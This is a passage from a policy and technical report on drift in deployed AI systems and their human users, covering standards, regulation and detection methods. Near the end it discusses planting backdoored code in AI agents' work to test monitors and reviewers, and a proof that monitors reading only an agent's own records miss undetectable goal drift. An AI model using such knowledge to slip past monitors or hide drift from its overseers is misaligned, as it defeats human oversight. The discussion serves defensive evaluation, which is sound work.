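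UL 4600 is instead built on the safety case, and the National Academies cite it as a good example of how to document a chain of claims and evidence. Each of its safety performance indicators tests one of those claims. After driverless cars entered a closed section of freeway, for example, a company might claim that its cars do this no more than once in ten million miles. If it happened twice in the first million miles, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, because a fleet that met it would have two or more such entries in a million miles less than 1% of the time. The company would then have to find out why, even if nobody had been hurt.

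UL 4600 lets the company set the thresholds, so an indicator is only as strict as the claim it tests. The standard is also meant for products that operate without human supervision, such as self-driving cars. It considers passengers, pedestrians and maintenance staff, but these cars have no driver who might become complacent. A hospital could use the indicators to monitor its reviewers, though the standard was not written for that.

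### Aviation freezes the model and tests the pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and do not change afterward. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. An authority certifies a particular design, so a model that kept learning in flight would no longer be the one it examined. Manufacturers can still retrain a model on the ground and apply for approval of the new version.

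Users can change even when the model is frozen, but aviation has separate rules for pilots. Airlines must test their pilots regularly, often every six months and usually in a simulator, and the tests include emergencies. A pilot who fails needs more training before flying passengers again. These tests are the clearest existing example of a legal duty to check whether people can still do what a safety argument assumes. They predate machine learning and do not measure whether pilots trust a particular AI system too much. Hospitals have no general equivalent for doctors who use diagnostic programs.

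Aviation's solution works partly because cockpits are alike and simulators are good. It is expensive, and it limits how quickly a model can adapt when conditions change.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in allowing planned updates. A company normally has to apply again before it makes a significant change to an approved medical device. Since December 2022, a law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under the FDA's final guidance on plans for AI, from December 2024, a plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

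A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes intensive-care software that analyses signals from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could plan to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detected as many real emergencies. The manufacturer would need a new review before claiming that a retrained version could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead.

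A plan for the intensive-care program in the earlier example might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain once a year on new records, with the same inputs and the same purpose |
| Test | On 5,000 recent patients, the new version must flag at least 80% of those who died and no more than 5% of those who survived |
| If it fails | Hospitals keep the old version |
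| Assessment of risks | Missed deaths, false alarms, and worse results for some age groups |
| Outside the plan | Use on children, or advice about treatment |

The feedback loop can defeat the plan, even though the plan looks strict. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 patients would have died if doctors had ignored the program, and the other 4,600 would have lived. The new version flags 320 of the 400 (80%) and 276 of the 4,600 (6%). It ought to fail because of these false alarms.

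Now suppose that the old version had flagged the same people, that doctors had accepted half of the false alarms, and that those 138 patients had died, as in the worst-case simulation by Adam and colleagues. The records now show 538 deaths and 4,462 survivors. The new version flags 458 (85%) of the patients who died and 138 (3.1%) of the survivors. It passes both tests because of deaths that the old version caused.

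The FDA could refuse such a plan and insist on test data that the program had not influenced. But a predetermined plan applies only when the company changes the software. If doctors gradually stop checking the flags, the company has no new version to test.

Companies must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. That rule helps when someone suspects the device, but when a false alarm leads to a death, the death makes the alarm look correct. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how people interact with them, which suggests that it had not settled on a measure.

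Outside medicine, the main US guidance on monitoring is voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations monitor a system's behaviour in use, collect feedback from users, and plan for incidents and changes, but each organisation decides what to measure and when to act. The framework also warns that AI systems may need maintenance more often than other software because of drift.

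### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to describing the whole problem. Its strictest rules concern high-risk systems, which include AI used in many medical devices and in hiring. Most duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and fewer fall on deployers, such as hospitals.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors that arise from interaction with people. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which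 the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Distribution shift can also occur without a feedback loop, for example when images come from a new X-ray machine.

The sentence on feedback loops leaves out some important cases. According to the Act's preamble, systems that "continue to learn" are those that adapt automatically. Engineers retrain the intensive-care program once a year, so its provider could argue that the sentence doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a frozen program whose users change. The general duty to perform consistently might cover both cases, but it doesn't specify how a provider should demonstrate consistency when performance depends partly on people.

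Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design and supply a system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, and override it. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An on-screen warning about automation bias might help a provider comply with Article 14, but knowing about the bias does not prevent it. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch the system's mistakes.

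The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, weakened a related duty. Employers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers made the change because they thought the stricter duty burdened smaller companies and did not suit every organisation.

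Article 43 of the EU AI Act allows planned changes, much as the FDA does. A provider normally needs a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The Act's definition of a substantial modification suggests that planned retraining by engineers could also be exempt. As with the FDA's plans, how well this works depends heavily on whether the tests use data that the system has already influenced.

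Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform over each system's lifetime, to check whether the systems still comply. Where relevant, providers must also study how a system interacts with other AI systems, which would cover the two hospital programs that reduced each other's accuracy. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, which could hide much of the evidence of a feedback loop in a policing system.

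### When the European rules apply

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which the July law postponed from August 2026. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Articles 43 and 72 are not in the postponed sections, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in those sections.

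The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and national authorities. The same law requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. The guidance will include a voluntary template instead of the binding one that the original Act would have introduced.

Older systems get an exemption. If a company sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can go on selling that model under the old rules as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design brings the full requirements into force. (The original Act also set a 2030 deadline for older systems meant for public authorities.)

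This exemption gives companies a reason not to improve old models. In the earlier study of hospital admissions, retraining every six months made predictions more accurate during and after the pandemic. A company with such a model might keep the outdated version to avoid a new assessment. A change in users would not end the exemption, because the design would be the same.

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a standard reflects the law before a reference to it is published in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, under the Council of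 the EU's text of the Act.

The state of three standards shows how far the work has come:

- Quality management (EN 18286): Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, lists its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its legal effect as a harmonised standard from 14 October.
- Risk management (prEN 18228): CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft open for comment in May 2026.
- Cybersecurity: CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* also went out for comment in May, with publication planned for January 2027.

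If the tracker's dates are right, companies can already use the first of these, the quality management standard, to prepare. But it covers how a company organises its work and does not specify how much drift is acceptable. The work programme also includes standards on human oversight and on accuracy and robustness, which would relate more directly to Articles 14 and 15.

If standards arrive too late or do not meet the Commission's request, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These give companies the same presumption of conformity, but the Commission would still have to decide what to measure.

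The Act also presumes that a system meets one of its data requirements if it was trained and tested on data from the "geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting" where people will use it. This is sensible when people start using the system. But if the system then changes how doctors behave, the data no longer describe its behavioural setting, so a one-time test can still count after its evidence is out of date.

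### What the National Academies found missing

The 2025 National Academies report concluded that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. Training usually minimises average error, so a model can score well even if it does worse on rare cases than on common ones. The report recommends that developers divide a system's intended conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and verify the system's accuracy in each.

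In what the committee calls an open world, new kinds of vehicle or disease keep appearing, so a fixed list of scenarios will not be enough. Systems need an "outer loop" in which they detect something new and developers collect data on it, then retrain and verify the system. The committee considers this loop a safety requirement, which is hard to reconcile with certifying a model once.

Detecting new situations is unreliable. A detector learns from examples its developers already have, so they must assume that future surprises will resemble those examples. The committee found that nobody can check this assumption before release. The same problem affects software that decides whether a car is still within its operational design domain. If that software uses a camera to detect fog, it may miss the fog for the same reason that the car's other cameras do.

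This analysis largely leaves out people. The report acknowledges that the usual engineering models have trouble capturing how people cause and prevent harm, and it mentions research that treats a person and a machine as one team. But it lists only three causes of distribution shift (gaps in the training data, differences between simulation and reality, and rare cases that become common), and omits people's responses to a system's output. The outer loop could therefore make things worse in a hospital, where retraining on new records may reinforce a program's mistakes. The committee's proposal needs another step, in which developers ask whether the system helped produce the new data.

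### Why the gaps persist

No one has agreed on what to measure. Hospitals could track how many faults get past the doctor and the program together, how often doctors overrule the program, or how well doctors do without it. These measures can conflict, and they can be hard to interpret. If doctors overrule a program less often, they may have become careless, or the program may have improved. Burton and McDermid also ask how a regulator can tell a real decline in safety from a temporary change that will correct itself, which nobody has answered in general.

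The evidence is also divided between organisations. A developer knows what changed in each version of the intensive-care program but may not know whether doctors looked at the patient before the flag. The hospital can find out how its doctors work but cannot compare them with doctors elsewhere or inspect the training data. Under the AI Act, deployers must monitor a system according to the provider's instructions and report certain risks. If those instructions do not mention doctors' habits, the developer and the hospital might not check them.

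The Act offers a partial remedy by requiring a provider and the companies that supply its models or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A hospital software company could use this requirement to insist on notice before its supplier updates a language model. The requirement exempts some free and open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models.

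Burton and McDermid also describe a proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, to divide the work between regulators. One would approve vehicles before release, and another would watch how they perform on the road. The second would work with any company whose cars did badly, and would revise the rules if every company's cars had the same problem. This could reveal patterns that no single operator can see, but someone would first have to settle who collects the data and who pays for it.

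Writing standards takes years because many countries and companies have to agree. Burton and McDermid note that committees often keep a standard's scope narrow to make agreement possible, and a loop that involves a developer, a hospital and its doctors does not fit a narrow scope. The European Commission asked for the AI Act's standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline moved to August 2026 and that delivery is projected for the second half of that year.

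To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some drafts could skip the final formal vote if the preceding consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation on these drafts go into the next version of the standard, so a standard may be published with a serious gap that a reviewer has already pointed out.

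### The case against standardising too early

A premature standard could make companies measure the wrong thing. In the intensive-care simulation, a common accuracy score barely moved while the program flagged more and more patients who would have lived. If a standard had used that score to measure drift, the program would have passed every year. The hospital would have been worse off than with no standard, because it would have had a certificate that seemed to rule out the problem.

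Early rules about how people use AI carry a similar risk. A committee might reasonably have required doctors to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, but doing so did not help in the heart-sound experiment. A legal requirement would have been harder to withdraw than a hospital's own policy.

Standards also affect who can compete, because large companies can pay for audits that small ones cannot afford. According to Burton and McDermid, published safety standards also set the minimum for good practice when liability is decided. A company that meets a weak standard may therefore have little reason to do more.

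These are good arguments against fixing a single number now, but weaker ones against having any standard. People already use these systems, and without common rules each company decides for itself what to record. Burton and McDermid describe three choices for regulators who lack a suitable standard: restrict a system until existing standards fit it, accept other evidence that it is equally safe, or prohibit it. The second choice leaves room for new methods, because developers have to show a safe outcome but can choose their technique.

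A standard could also require records first and set thresholds later. Developers would log every version and what data it learned from, while deployers would log whether people saw the system's output before deciding and whether they followed it. Regulators could then compare measures across many hospitals before choosing one. Detailed logs can become a way to surveil staff. But a poor choice of records is easier to correct than a poor safety limit that companies have spent years designing their products to meet.

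### A proposed standard for agents that change

Many AI agents keep notes and learned procedures from one task to the next, so they can change in use even if nobody retrains the model. This is one reason records might come first. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) proposes an "agent evolution standard" built around four questions. The table applies them to the hospital agent that saved a note to double its orders during a shortage.

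| Gu's question | Application to the supply agent |
|---|---|
| What persists? | The note about the shortage, kept separate from the agent's spending limit |
| What updates? | The agent may edit its notes, but a person must approve a higher limit |
| What is measured? | Wrong orders over many months, including mistakes that return after a fix |
| What is auditable? | When the agent wrote the note, why, and which orders relied on it |

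Answering these questions would have made the mistake easier to find and reverse. Gu adds that an agent should check an old note against current conditions before acting on it, because a note can become wrong even if nobody edits it. In this case, the agent would have checked whether the shortage was over.

The proposal lists questions but sets no test that an agent could pass or fail. Gu accepts that evaluating a whole system costs more than scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks, and that the results are harder to standardise. Gu argues that evaluators should still measure cost, outdated memory and the risks of using tools, because these determine whether an agent is usable. That justifies the expense, but it doesn't show that results from one hospital would apply to another.

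All four questions concern the agent. A hospital could answer each of them well even if its staff had stopped reading the orders they approve. A standard for the whole system would need a fifth question about how the people who rely on the agent have changed. Airlines already check for some of these changes when they test pilots in simulators.

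## How can drift be detected?

Airlines know which skills to test in a pilot, but operators of most other AI systems first have to decide where to look for drift. They can monitor the data going into the system, the system's errors, the people who use it, or the results that the people and the system produce together. In the intensive-care example, each change would show up in a different one of these places.

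| Change | Input data | Errors in the records | Share of false alarms that doctors catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population ages, but the program still predicts well | Shift | No change | No change |
| A new treatment saves patients who would have died | No change | Rise | No change |
| Doctors stop checking the flags | No change | May fall | Falls |

In the last case, recorded errors may fall because a false alarm that leads to a patient's death counts as a correct prediction. A hospital that monitored only its data and its error rate could therefore mistake careless checking for an improvement in the program.

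### Inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common way to check whether an input has changed. A hospital could apply it to patients' ages as follows:

1. Take the ages of 500 patients from the time when the hospital approved the program, and the ages of the latest 500.
2. For every age, work out what share of each group is younger.
3. Find the age at which the two shares differ most.
4. Raise an alarm if that gap is larger than chance would produce one time in 20. For groups of this size, the limit is 8.6 percentage points.

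If 50% of the earlier patients were under 65 but only 40% of the latest ones are, the gap is at least 10 points and the alarm goes off.

A program with 20 inputs needs 20 drift tests, one for each input. If the inputs are unrelated and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The detector in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard remedy, dividing the 5% among the inputs, so each input has to shift further before the detector flags it.

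A real shift may also be harmless. With 50,000 patients in each group, the limit falls to 0.9 points, so a trivial change in ages would set off the alarm. Panda and colleagues point out that new cases may lie far from the boundary between a model's two answers, on the correct side. For example, a ward might admit more young patients whom the program easily recognises as likely to survive. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that in fraud detection, the inputs shifted from period to period but performance did not drop significantly.

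Teams often monitor inputs because the true outcomes are missing or late, according to Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They suggest reproducing the observed shift in older data with known outcomes, then checking how the model performs. Engineers first have to work out whether the population changed or a fault in the data pipeline altered the numbers, because either can cause the same shift. The method estimates the damage from a shift in inputs, but no input test can detect that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes, as happened when doctors redefined sepsis.

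The result also depends on which periods the hospital compares. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) describe a measurement whose average climbs steadily from about 0 to about 10. A detector that compares the first half of the period with the second gets averages of roughly 2.5 and 7.5, so it registers only half the change. They add that there is usually no way to check whether an alarm was correct, because real data don't come with a record of when drift occurred.

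In tests of models with and without drift detectors on 11 streams of real or partly real data, ordinary methods often did better than those that reacted to drift. Detectors that raise frequent alarms can look good simply because each alarm triggers retraining on newer data, so better accuracy after an alarm is poor evidence that the detector found a real problem. The models in these tests could not influence the data. In a hospital where they can, frequent retraining may do harm.

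### Errors

A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small pieces of evidence until there is enough for an alarm. Suppose 80% of a program's flags were right at launch, and the hospital wants to notice if that share falls to 60%. It could keep a score:

1. Start at 0.
2. After each flag, add 0.7 if the flag was wrong or subtract 0.3 if it was right.
3. If the score drops below 0, set it back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 5.

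While 80% of flags are right, the score tends to fall by 0.1 per flag and stays near 0. If only 60% are right, it tends to rise by 0.1 per flag, and the alarm goes off after about 40 to 50 flags. By a rough calculation, a false alarm occurs about once every 2,000 flags. Without step 3, a long good period would push the score far below 0, and a later decline would first have to cancel that out.

This chart works best when the hospital knows roughly how large a fall to look for. ADWIN, another popular method, keeps a window of recent results instead. The window grows while nothing seems to change and shrinks when the data change (*A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining*, 2021).

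Both methods have to wait for outcomes if they track errors. A hospital learns whether a 30-day readmission forecast was right only after a month. At ten flags a day, the CUSUM alarm would come about 35 days after the decline began, and doctors would already have received about 350 of the less accurate flags. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), which develops a CUSUM chart for clinical programs, assumes that outcomes are known immediately and leaves delays to later research.

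### When the advice changes the outcome

Outcomes may also mislead when they arrive. Suppose a program flags 100 patients who each have a 50% risk of readmission, and a follow-up appointment halves that risk. If all 100 get an appointment, 25 return to hospital, and the program seems to be right only 25% of the time. If the doctors then lose faith in the program and follow up with only half of the next 100 such patients, about 38 return. The program appears to have improved, although only the doctors' behavior has changed.

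*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies how to correct for this. One method gives extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. If doctors skip follow-up for 20 of the 100 flagged patients, and 10 of those 20 return, the hospital counts each of the 20 as five patients. That gives 50 returns per 100, the true risk without follow-up.

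The correction depends on two assumptions. First, every kind of patient must have some chance of going without follow-up. An accurate program makes this assumption less likely to hold, because doctors who trust it act on nearly every flag. Second, the records must contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. If doctors skip follow-up for patients who show signs of being well that nobody wrote down, those 20 patients aren't typical of the 100.

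Feng and colleagues compared an uncorrected CUSUM chart with six corrected ones in twelve simulated settings where patients' risk changed suddenly after the 500th patient. The uncorrected chart was the fastest to detect the change when it affected everyone, but was one of the slowest in some other settings. The best-performing corrected charts tested whether the program's predictions were too extreme for any group of patients, rather than tracking its overall accuracy.

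For three of the six corrected charts, the researchers assigned patients to treatment partly at random. Random assignment removes the need for the second assumption because chance, rather than an unrecorded impression, decides who gets follow-up. In the simulation, random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got follow-up, the less common treatment, but slowed detection when the change affected the others. Feng and colleagues concluded that a chart without random assignment would be reasonable for this program.

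### Telling self-caused drift from outside change

Experiments can also show whether an AI system is causing the drift. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes an experiment in which a search engine adds a small random amount to each prediction it uses today, then checks whether tomorrow's prediction for the same item changes with that amount. Because the amount is random, only feedback can make tomorrow's prediction depend on it. If adding 1 today raises tomorrow's prediction by 0.6, the loop gain is 0.6.

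Measuring the gain precisely takes a lot of data. If the added noise is a fifth as large as the natural variation in tomorrow's predictions, 100,000 predictions are enough to measure the gain to within about 0.03. With 1,000 predictions, the margin is about 0.3, which is often too wide to show whether the gain is above or below 1. Adding more noise would narrow the margin, but as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes, it also makes the predictions worse.

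In a pilot study, Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to a search engine's old logs, and their method recovered the feedback's general shape. The method applies when a fixed model makes repeated predictions about the same items. In the intensive-care example, the feedback loop runs through yearly retraining and different patients, so this kind of experiment would miss most of it.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, take a more drastic approach. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, replaces some or all of a model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It has three stages:

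1. Divide one input into bands and give every case in a band the same prediction, alternating from band to band. After a set number of cases, called a trial, swap the predictions.
2. Compare the start and end of each trial to see how the mix of cases has changed, keeping correct predictions separate from incorrect ones.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the changes differ between correct and incorrect predictions.

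For example, a lender might approve everyone under 40 and refuse everyone older, then do the reverse. If approvals attract similar applicants, each age group should grow while the lender approves it and stop growing when it is refused. A recession might also bring in more young applicants, but that growth would not start and stop each time the lender switched.

The researchers knew of no data set with confirmed performative drift, so they generated their own. Each run had 100,000 cases with a single input, and a prediction that matched a chosen target made similar cases more common. They ran each setting 50 times. Longer trials and stronger drift made detection more likely. In further runs, matching predictions made similar cases rarer:

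| Strength of performative drift | Runs in which the method detected it |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% across the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues had set the statistical test to a 1% level, so false alarms were often far more common than intended, though the researchers call this range promising.

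They also added performative drift to three real data sets. The method detected the drift almost every time in data on drinking water and loans, except when the drift was weakest. On credit card data, in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, the method failed at every strength of drift. That is discouraging for safety, where the cases that matter most are often rare.

Sudden outside changes rarely made the method give wrong results unless they came more often than the swaps. A gradual outside change could cause a false alarm, or hide real performative drift, if it moved many cases from one band to the next during a trial. The method also requires the correct answer for each case, and people have to respond before the trial ends.

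Detection became less reliable when the researchers sent a quarter of the cases to an ordinary model that also caused drift. That model soon brought the simulated population to a stable point, where the mix of cases stopped changing. The method therefore has to detect drift before the system settles, and it would miss a system that had already settled at a bad stable point.

ADWIN, paired with the same ordinary model, detected performative drift more reliably than the new method, but it can't distinguish changes caused by the model from changes with outside causes. A detector based on rising errors missed the drift in every setting because the feedback made the model's predictions more accurate.

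A yes-or-no answer may not be enough in practice. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that real shifts are rarely entirely self-caused. It models the data as a mixture in which a number between 0 and 1 gives the weight of outside change. An operator would want to know that number before deciding whether to retrain, but the checkerboard method doesn't estimate it.

### When experiments would be unethical

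All of these experiments deliberately give some people worse advice or less of it. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that misclassifying cases on purpose may be unethical. It clearly would be in intensive care, where nobody could justify using a checkerboard pattern to decide which patients to mark as likely to die.

Withholding advice is easier to defend when experts don't know whether the advice helps, and when any harm would be small and reversible. A navigation app could leave some willing drivers on their usual route. A hospital could randomise follow-up calls among patients near the cutoff for a call, where doctors disagree about who needs one. But once good evidence shows that a sepsis warning saves lives, hiding it from doctors to measure drift would be wrong.

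Refusing every experiment also carries a risk, because the evidence that a warning saves lives can go out of date. To test a retrained version of the program fairly, a hospital needs records that the program has not influenced, which come from patients whose doctors never saw its output. A group of hospitals could get such records by introducing a new program at its sites in random order. This delays the advice for some patients but doesn't take it away from anyone who already has it. Feng and colleagues also mention encouragement designs, in which researchers prompt some randomly chosen people to do something without preventing the others from doing it.

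### Testing people without the AI system

Skill and vigilance need separate tests. The most direct test of skill is to measure performance with the AI system switched off. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, a hospital would need about 650 unaided examinations before the change and 650 after it. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 42 examinations each in the first three months. At that rate, one doctor would take almost four years to complete 650.

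Unaided checks therefore suit a department better than an individual. Testing people on recorded cases with known answers is quicker, as simulator tests are for pilots, but people may try harder when they know they are being tested. A good score also shows only that they have kept the skill, and participants in the heart-sound experiment gave up correct answers even though they had kept theirs.

### Override rates

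Many systems already log how often people overrule them, so override rates take little extra work to collect. They are hard to interpret, as an invented example with 1,000 outputs in each period shows.

| Period | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overruled | Right outputs overruled | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| Reviewers get worse | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| AI system improves | 50 | 40 | 20 | 6% |

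The override rate stays at 10% when the reviewers get worse. It falls when the AI system improves, even though the reviewers still catch 80% of its errors. A manager who watched only this rate would investigate the period when the AI system improved instead of the period when the reviewers got worse.

According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), relying on an AI system too much or too little harms performance. The paper cites a proposal by Schemmer and colleagues to measure how often people who were wrong switch to the system's correct answer, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the system is wrong. Both measures require the correct answer and a record of people's answers before they saw the system's output.

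### Planted errors

Managers can plant errors themselves, so that they know the correct answers and can measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of the AI system's errors, and a manager wants to know if that has fallen to 60%. By the usual statistical standards (a one-sided 5% level and 80% power), the manager needs to plant about 30 errors. If the manager raises an alarm when the reviewer catches 20 or fewer of the 30, the test would detect the fall 82% of the time and give a false alarm about 6% of the time.

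If 5% of ordinary cases contain an error, it would take about 600 cases to collect 30 errors, or about 3,000 if the rate is 1%. Somebody would also have to check all those cases thoroughly to find the errors the reviewer missed. By planting 30 errors, the manager avoids both the wait and the extra checking.

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for years. Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners in the United States must take remedial training if their monthly score falls below a set standard.

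People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see, so planting threats may improve detection as well as measure it. A score from a period with many planted threats may therefore overstate what screeners would catch without them.

Planted errors can reveal problems that other checks miss. Duolingo, which runs an online English exam, sent its proctors intentionally false AI reports of cheating. The proctors accepted half of them, despite scoring 90% on the company's calibration measures, according to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026). After the company redesigned the screen and told proctors to look for independent evidence in the video, they correctly rejected 71%.

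Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed that an AI system had given it. How often reviewers catch colleagues' mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how often they catch an AI system's. Reviewers' confidence is not a reliable guide either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked AI agents' work that contained hidden defects, and they were often highly confident even when they missed the defects.

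### The interaction as a whole

A person and an AI system can each do well on separate tests and still fail together. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore evaluates a specific combination of agent, reviewer and review rules, and treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or state as an assumption. Tests of the agent alone can hide large differences in the work left for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from this research in which two systems had almost the same accuracy alone, but to reach 76% overall reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and only 29.6% of the other's.

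Planted errors can also test AI monitors and human reviewers together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of their AI agents and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the reviewers. This would catch cases in which a monitor shares the agent's blind spots and never passes the problem to a person, and it would count flaws in areas that no monitor covers. According to the paper, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the human reviewers who work behind such monitors.

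Testing the whole chain measures what matters most, but it takes far more data than testing the reviewers alone. In the earlier fault-checking example, the share of faults that got past both the AI system and the reviewer rose from 1% to 1.5%, because reviewers went from missing 20% of the system's errors to missing 50%. A manager would need to plant about 2,800 faults to detect that rise. Detecting the reviewers' decline would take only about 13 faults that the AI system appears to have missed. It therefore makes sense to test reviewers often and the whole chain occasionally.

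### Loss of diversity across users

People who use the same AI system may start to produce similar work. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, suggest treating this as an early warning. In one example, several teams in an organisation use the same writing assistant. Each document looks fine by itself, but over time the same narrative structure appears in unrelated tasks.

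A simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen reports give the same main reason for a decision. If staff use ten reasons equally often, the chance is 10%. If one reason comes to appear in half of the reports and the other nine remain equally common, the chance rises to 28%. An organisation can calculate this every week without waiting for outcomes or tracking individual users. Rising similarity could mean that people's mistakes are also becoming more alike, which would make a second person's check less useful.

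People may also converge because the AI system is right. If a good diagnostic program helps every doctor recognise the same disease, their reports should become more alike. To check whether this is the reason, a hospital would have to compare the reports with confirmed diagnoses, or with reports from doctors who don't use the program. Skumanich and Kim leave this interpretation to human reviewers. Their framework is conceptual and includes no data, so it's unclear how often a loss of diversity comes before harm.

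### Tracing drift to its source

After detecting drift, an operator needs to know where it began. Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a benchmark for this from ALFRED, an existing collection of simulated household tasks. They altered 1,918 recordings, each in one of five ways:

- World: an object moves to an unexpected place (318 recordings).
- Perception: the agent misidentifies an object or sees one that isn't there (400).
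- Policy: the agent repeats itself or takes wrong actions (400).
- Constraint: a new rule, such as a locked fridge, blocks later actions (400).
- Human override: a person takes control for three to eight steps (400).

The "person" in the last group is a script. Real people took part only as auditors, checking whether the labels matched the recordings. Three of them gave 470 verdicts and confirmed the label 98.1% of the time.

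The researchers trained several kinds of model to identify the affected layer of the system, the responsible actor and the exact mechanism. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts each category equally.

| Task | Random guessing | Logistic regression | Best neural network overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected layer (5 options) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Responsible actor (4 options) | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
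| Mechanism (10 options) | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

These scores exclude a data field that revealed when drift began, because the software that altered the recordings also filled in this field from the moment of the change. One model found the exact step at which drift began in 98% of cases with the field, but only 22% without it. Without the field, its estimates were off by about eight steps on average, compared with about four for the best model on this task. Any benchmark with artificial drift could contain a similar leak.

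TRACE covers abrupt changes within a single task, and Zuniga and colleagues say that real deviations are more mixed and gradual. Since the scripted person in TRACE never becomes tired or more trusting, a good score doesn't show that a model could detect a reviewer who slowly stops checking.

### What a record cannot show

Some drift leaves no trace in a system's own records, however good the detector. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove this for drift away from an authorised goal. The proof has two premises:

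- Two possible runs of the system leave exactly the same internal record, although one has drifted from its goal and the other has not.
- The monitor sees only that record.

The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Adding monitors does not help if they all read the same record.

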